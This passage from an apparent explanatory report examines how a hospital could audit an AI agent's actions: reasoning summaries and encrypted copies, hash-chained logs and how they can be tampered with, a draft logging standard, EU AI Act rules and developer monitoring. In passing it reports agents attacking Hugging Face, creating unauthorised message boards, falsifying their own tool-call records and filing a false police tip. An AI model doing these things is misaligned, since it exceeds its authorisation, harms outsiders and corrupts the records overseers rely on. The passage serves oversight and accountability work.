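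Those questions included how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. Simon Willison's timeline, compiled from a talk by OpenAI, starts with a training run on 7 May, two months before the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that other companies' agents have done the same. An auditor would need that history to choose sensible starting odds.

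## What deployed systems record and who may read it

Wijk and colleagues could examine why agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them the agents' raw reasoning. A hospital that runs its booking agent on a commercial model normally doesn't receive that reasoning. The records it can show an auditor depend on what the model's developer returns, what the hospital's own gateway logs, and how long the developer and the hospital keep them.

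### What developers return to their customers

The hospital's software sends each request to the developer's servers and gets back the model's answer, its tool calls and a limited record of its reasoning. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, says that the company does not expose the raw reasoning but that customers can ask for a summary. Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with an optional summary. Customers can get the raw text from open-weight models they run themselves, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains for its own open-weight models.

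| Model | Readable record of the reasoning | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary, if the customer asks for one | On request, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic's Claude | A summary, which recent models return only on request | With every block of reasoning |
| Google's Gemini | A summary, which may be empty | With every reasoning step |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | The raw text | Not needed |

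The missing text can be most of what a model writes. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning. The customer pays for every token and can see the count, so an auditor at least knows how much reasoning there was.

Access to the reasoning has narrowed. In October 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models should contact the sales team. On most of the models released since, even the summary is off by default. If the hospital had not turned summaries on before the disputed morning, its records would contain an empty field instead of a summary.

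The encrypted copy of the reasoning could be useful to an auditor. Anthropic puts the full reasoning, encrypted, in a field called the signature. The customer sends this field back, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue its work. A hospital that saved the signatures would therefore have the complete reasoning from that morning, in a form only Anthropic can read. Anthropic describes decryption as a way to continue a conversation and doesn't offer it for audits, but the hospital could ask Anthropic to decrypt the signatures for one.

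OpenAI's guide does not specify how many days OpenAI keeps stored reasoning. Organisations whose agreement with OpenAI means it retains none of their data have to request the encrypted copy of the reasoning with every call. They can't request it after an incident, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand what it might need.

These restrictions also limit counterfactual replay. On Anthropic's newest models, each encrypted reasoning block works only with the conversation that came before it. If an investigator deletes the malicious email and sends back the reasoning that followed, the request can fail. The investigator can still replay the run from just before the email. But they can't edit the agent's original reasoning to test whether it mattered, because Anthropic's servers use the encrypted version and ignore any text the customer puts in its place. Asking the agent to explain itself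 may not work either, since several Claude models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in an answer.

### Why a summary is weaker evidence

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the email, the agent may not have mentioned it in its reasoning, or the summarising model may have left it out.

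This makes the lack of any mention of the email in a summary weaker evidence that the email didn't matter. On the earlier estimate from Young's hint tests, finding no mention in the full reasoning would cut the odds that the email mattered to about 30% of their previous value. If the summary kept only four out of five mentions, finding none in the summary would cut the odds only to 44% of their previous value (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). The four-in-five figure is invented, and an auditor would need a measured one from the developer.

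A summary can also omit the wording that a finding depends on. In the Hugging Face case, one agent stated that the user had authorised only the target server, which showed that it knew the limits of its task. A summary such as "considered whether the target was in scope" would be accurate but would not show what the agent had concluded.

Summaries of a model's reasoning are easy to mistake for the reasoning itself. The sample summary in OpenAI's guide is in the first person, as if the model were thinking aloud. Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent, and these look the same as summarised reasoning when the customer has turned summaries on. An auditor could quote "Checking patient 4471's record for the follow-up date" as the agent's reasoning when it was a status message for the clinic desk.

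### How a hash-chained log works

The hospital's own log is under its control, so an auditor has to ask whether anyone has changed it. A common safeguard uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, gives the rule as

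```
prev_hash(N)  =  SHA-256( record N − 1, written in a standard layout )
```

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The standard layout matters because an extra space would change the hash. Three records from the clinic might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
record 1   09:13:40   read_inbox               prev_hash = none
record 2   09:14:07   open_record      4471    prev_hash = 7c1e   (hash of record 1)
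record 3   09:14:31   write_calendar   4471    prev_hash = e90b   (hash of record 2)
```

If somebody changes the patient number in record 2 to 4480, the hash of that record changes to, say, 52af. Record 3 still contains the old hash, e90b, so a check of the chain fails there. To hide the change, they would have to update the hash stored in record 3, then the one in every later record in turn.

Someone who controls the whole file can do that. They could delete record 2 and give record 3 the hash of record 1, and the chain would still pass every check. They could also change record 3 without touching anything else, because no later record contains its hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging package for agents, describes the usual remedy, an outside witness who periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has noted three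 records and the hospital later produces two, the deletion is obvious. Records written since the witness's last visit are unprotected, so with hourly visits someone has up to an hour to rewrite them.

Even with a witness, the chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent bypassed the gateway to reach the records system, the log would have no entry for that access and would still pass every check. The chain also preserves the agent's stated reason, such as "opened record to find appointment date", whether or not it is accurate, so runs A and B would both leave a valid chain.

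### What a draft standard asks agents to record

Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, specifies in detail what an agent's audit record should contain. The proposal has no official standing and expires in February 2027. The 12 mandatory fields include the time, the agent, the type of action, the outcome and the previous hash, but there is no mandatory field for the action's purpose. A record of a decision can optionally include a hash of the agent's reasoning.

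A hash of the reasoning can prove that a text someone produces later matches the original, but it can't be used to recover the original. If the hospital used a closed model, it never had the raw reasoning, so it could hash only the summary or the encrypted copy.

The proposal also forbids raw inputs, outputs and tool parameters in the log, to protect personal data. The entry for the disputed call would contain a hash in place of the patient number. To find out whose record the agent had opened, an auditor would need the original data, which the proposal allows to be kept in a separate store. The hash is weak protection for a short patient number. A four-digit number has only 10,000 possible values, and anyone who knows the format of the request could try them all almost instantly.

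Other parts of the proposal would help more. It recommends that a gateway or other component independent of the agent write the records wherever an outside authority has certified the agent's identity. The Hugging Face case supports this, because agents there falsified some of their own tool-call records. The proposal also distinguishes records written before an action from those written afterwards, because only a record written beforehand can prove that a permission check came first. For high-risk systems, it requires such a record before the agent changes anything outside itself. This rule would not cover the call that matters most to the clinic, opening patient 4471's record, because that call changes nothing.

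When a patient uses their legal right to have data erased, the hospital replaces the record with a marker that keeps the original hash, so the break in the chain can pass the check. An auditor should compare these markers with the erasure requests, since someone could also use a marker to hide an inconvenient entry.

### How developers monitor their own agents

Developers can read the raw reasoning of their own models and have begun using it to supervise their internal agents. In a July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI says it aims to monitor the reasoning in all tool-connected workloads. Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June for monitoring internal agents that write code and act on its systems. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Google expects to need increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee such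 agents.

Published figures mostly concern the computing that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, at first added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one on the small share that looked risky. OpenAI has published how many internal programming runs its monitor flagged. An auditor would also want to know how many alerts people reviewed, how many they confirmed and how long this took, which these figures don't show. As an example of the harm delay can cause, Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

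Outsiders see the results of this monitoring only if the developer shares them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was over how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email, which she said was a mistake she reported within minutes.

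OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. The public record does not show who is right. Either way, the dismissals could make employees more cautious when they decide what an outside investigator may read, and an investigator has few other ways to find out what is missing.

### Where the rules ask for events and not for reasons

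The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known logging requirement. Under Article 12, as Sharif quotes it, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deploying organisation to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow time for audits and investigations.

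None of these articles requires anyone to record or keep the model's reasoning. A log showing that the booking agent opened record 4471 at 09:14 could satisfy them in both run A and run B.

Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it can do so without the model's reasoning, for example by describing the criteria it applied. Opening a patient's record probably isn't a decision of this kind, so the patient in run B could not use the article to find out why the agent looked at her diagnoses.

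The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and emergency medical triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Sharif's proposal still gives the old date, although it appeared in August. A clinic's booking agent may not count as high-risk, in which case these logging duties would not apply to it.

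Voluntary guidance has started to recommend more monitoring and logging. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring agents' chains of thought for signs of unsafe plans. Recent guidance on managing the risks of agents also recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The hospital needs that last item to distinguish run A from run B. But a company that builds its agent on a closed model can't log reasoning it never receives, and even a full trace may omit the email.

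### Whether to keep the full reasoning

*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of scrutiny. It begins with incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In such a case, the remedy and perhaps the responsible party depend on whether the agent misread its instructions, followed text it found online or knew that the tip was false.

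The people affected by an agent's actions also have an interest in seeing its reasoning. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a human, limit them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. A patient contesting the use of her record would be in a much stronger position with the agent's reasoning than with only a log line.

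Privacy is a serious argument against keeping everything. The booking agent's reasoning is likely to repeat names, appointments and diagnoses, so storing it creates a second copy of the patient data, perhaps with weaker protection. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format of agent records to specify from the start what an organisation logs, who can see it and how long it is kept. The hospital could, for example, delete the reasoning after a few weeks unless someone disputed the run, and let only the audit office read it.

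Developers withhold the text for several reasons. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic's guide refers to preventing misuse. Commercial secrecy is probably another reason, since a competitor could use the raw text to train its own model. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what the investigators could quote. Secrecy is a better argument against publishing reasoning than against keeping it, because a developer could keep the text, or let customers keep the encrypted copy, and decrypt it for an investigator who had agreed to confidentiality.

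Srikumar and Nguyen also object to the cost of retaining and processing every reasoning step, which they consider impractical. They recommend more detailed records for high-risk deployments. Storage alone looks affordable for an organisation like the one in the earlier example. If each of its 100,000 daily runs produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning, at about four bytes per token, it would need roughly 4 gigabytes a day, or 720 gigabytes for six months. Having a model read those billion tokens a day would cost more, but an audit requires reading only the disputed runs.

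In network security, companies often sample traffic, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. Random sampling is useful for studying general patterns but is a poor choice for audits. If 10 runs a day were bad, an organisation that kept the reasoning from one run in 1,000 would capture a bad one every 100 days on average. For the same money, it would be more useful to keep all the reasoning from agents that handle patient records and none from one that summarises meeting notes.

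Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's finding that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, so a developer that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer models with shorter reasoning. A customer would then have less reasoning to read, even after keeping every word.

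Finally, some researchers worry that judging the reasoning will change how models write it. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile partly because training against a monitor can teach a model to leave things out. This concern is about how developers use stored reasoning. An auditor who reads the reasoning from one disputed incident doesn't change how the model writes unless the verdict is used in later training. Developers who keep reasoning for audits should therefore record who has used it and for what, including whether any of it, or any score based on it, was used in training.
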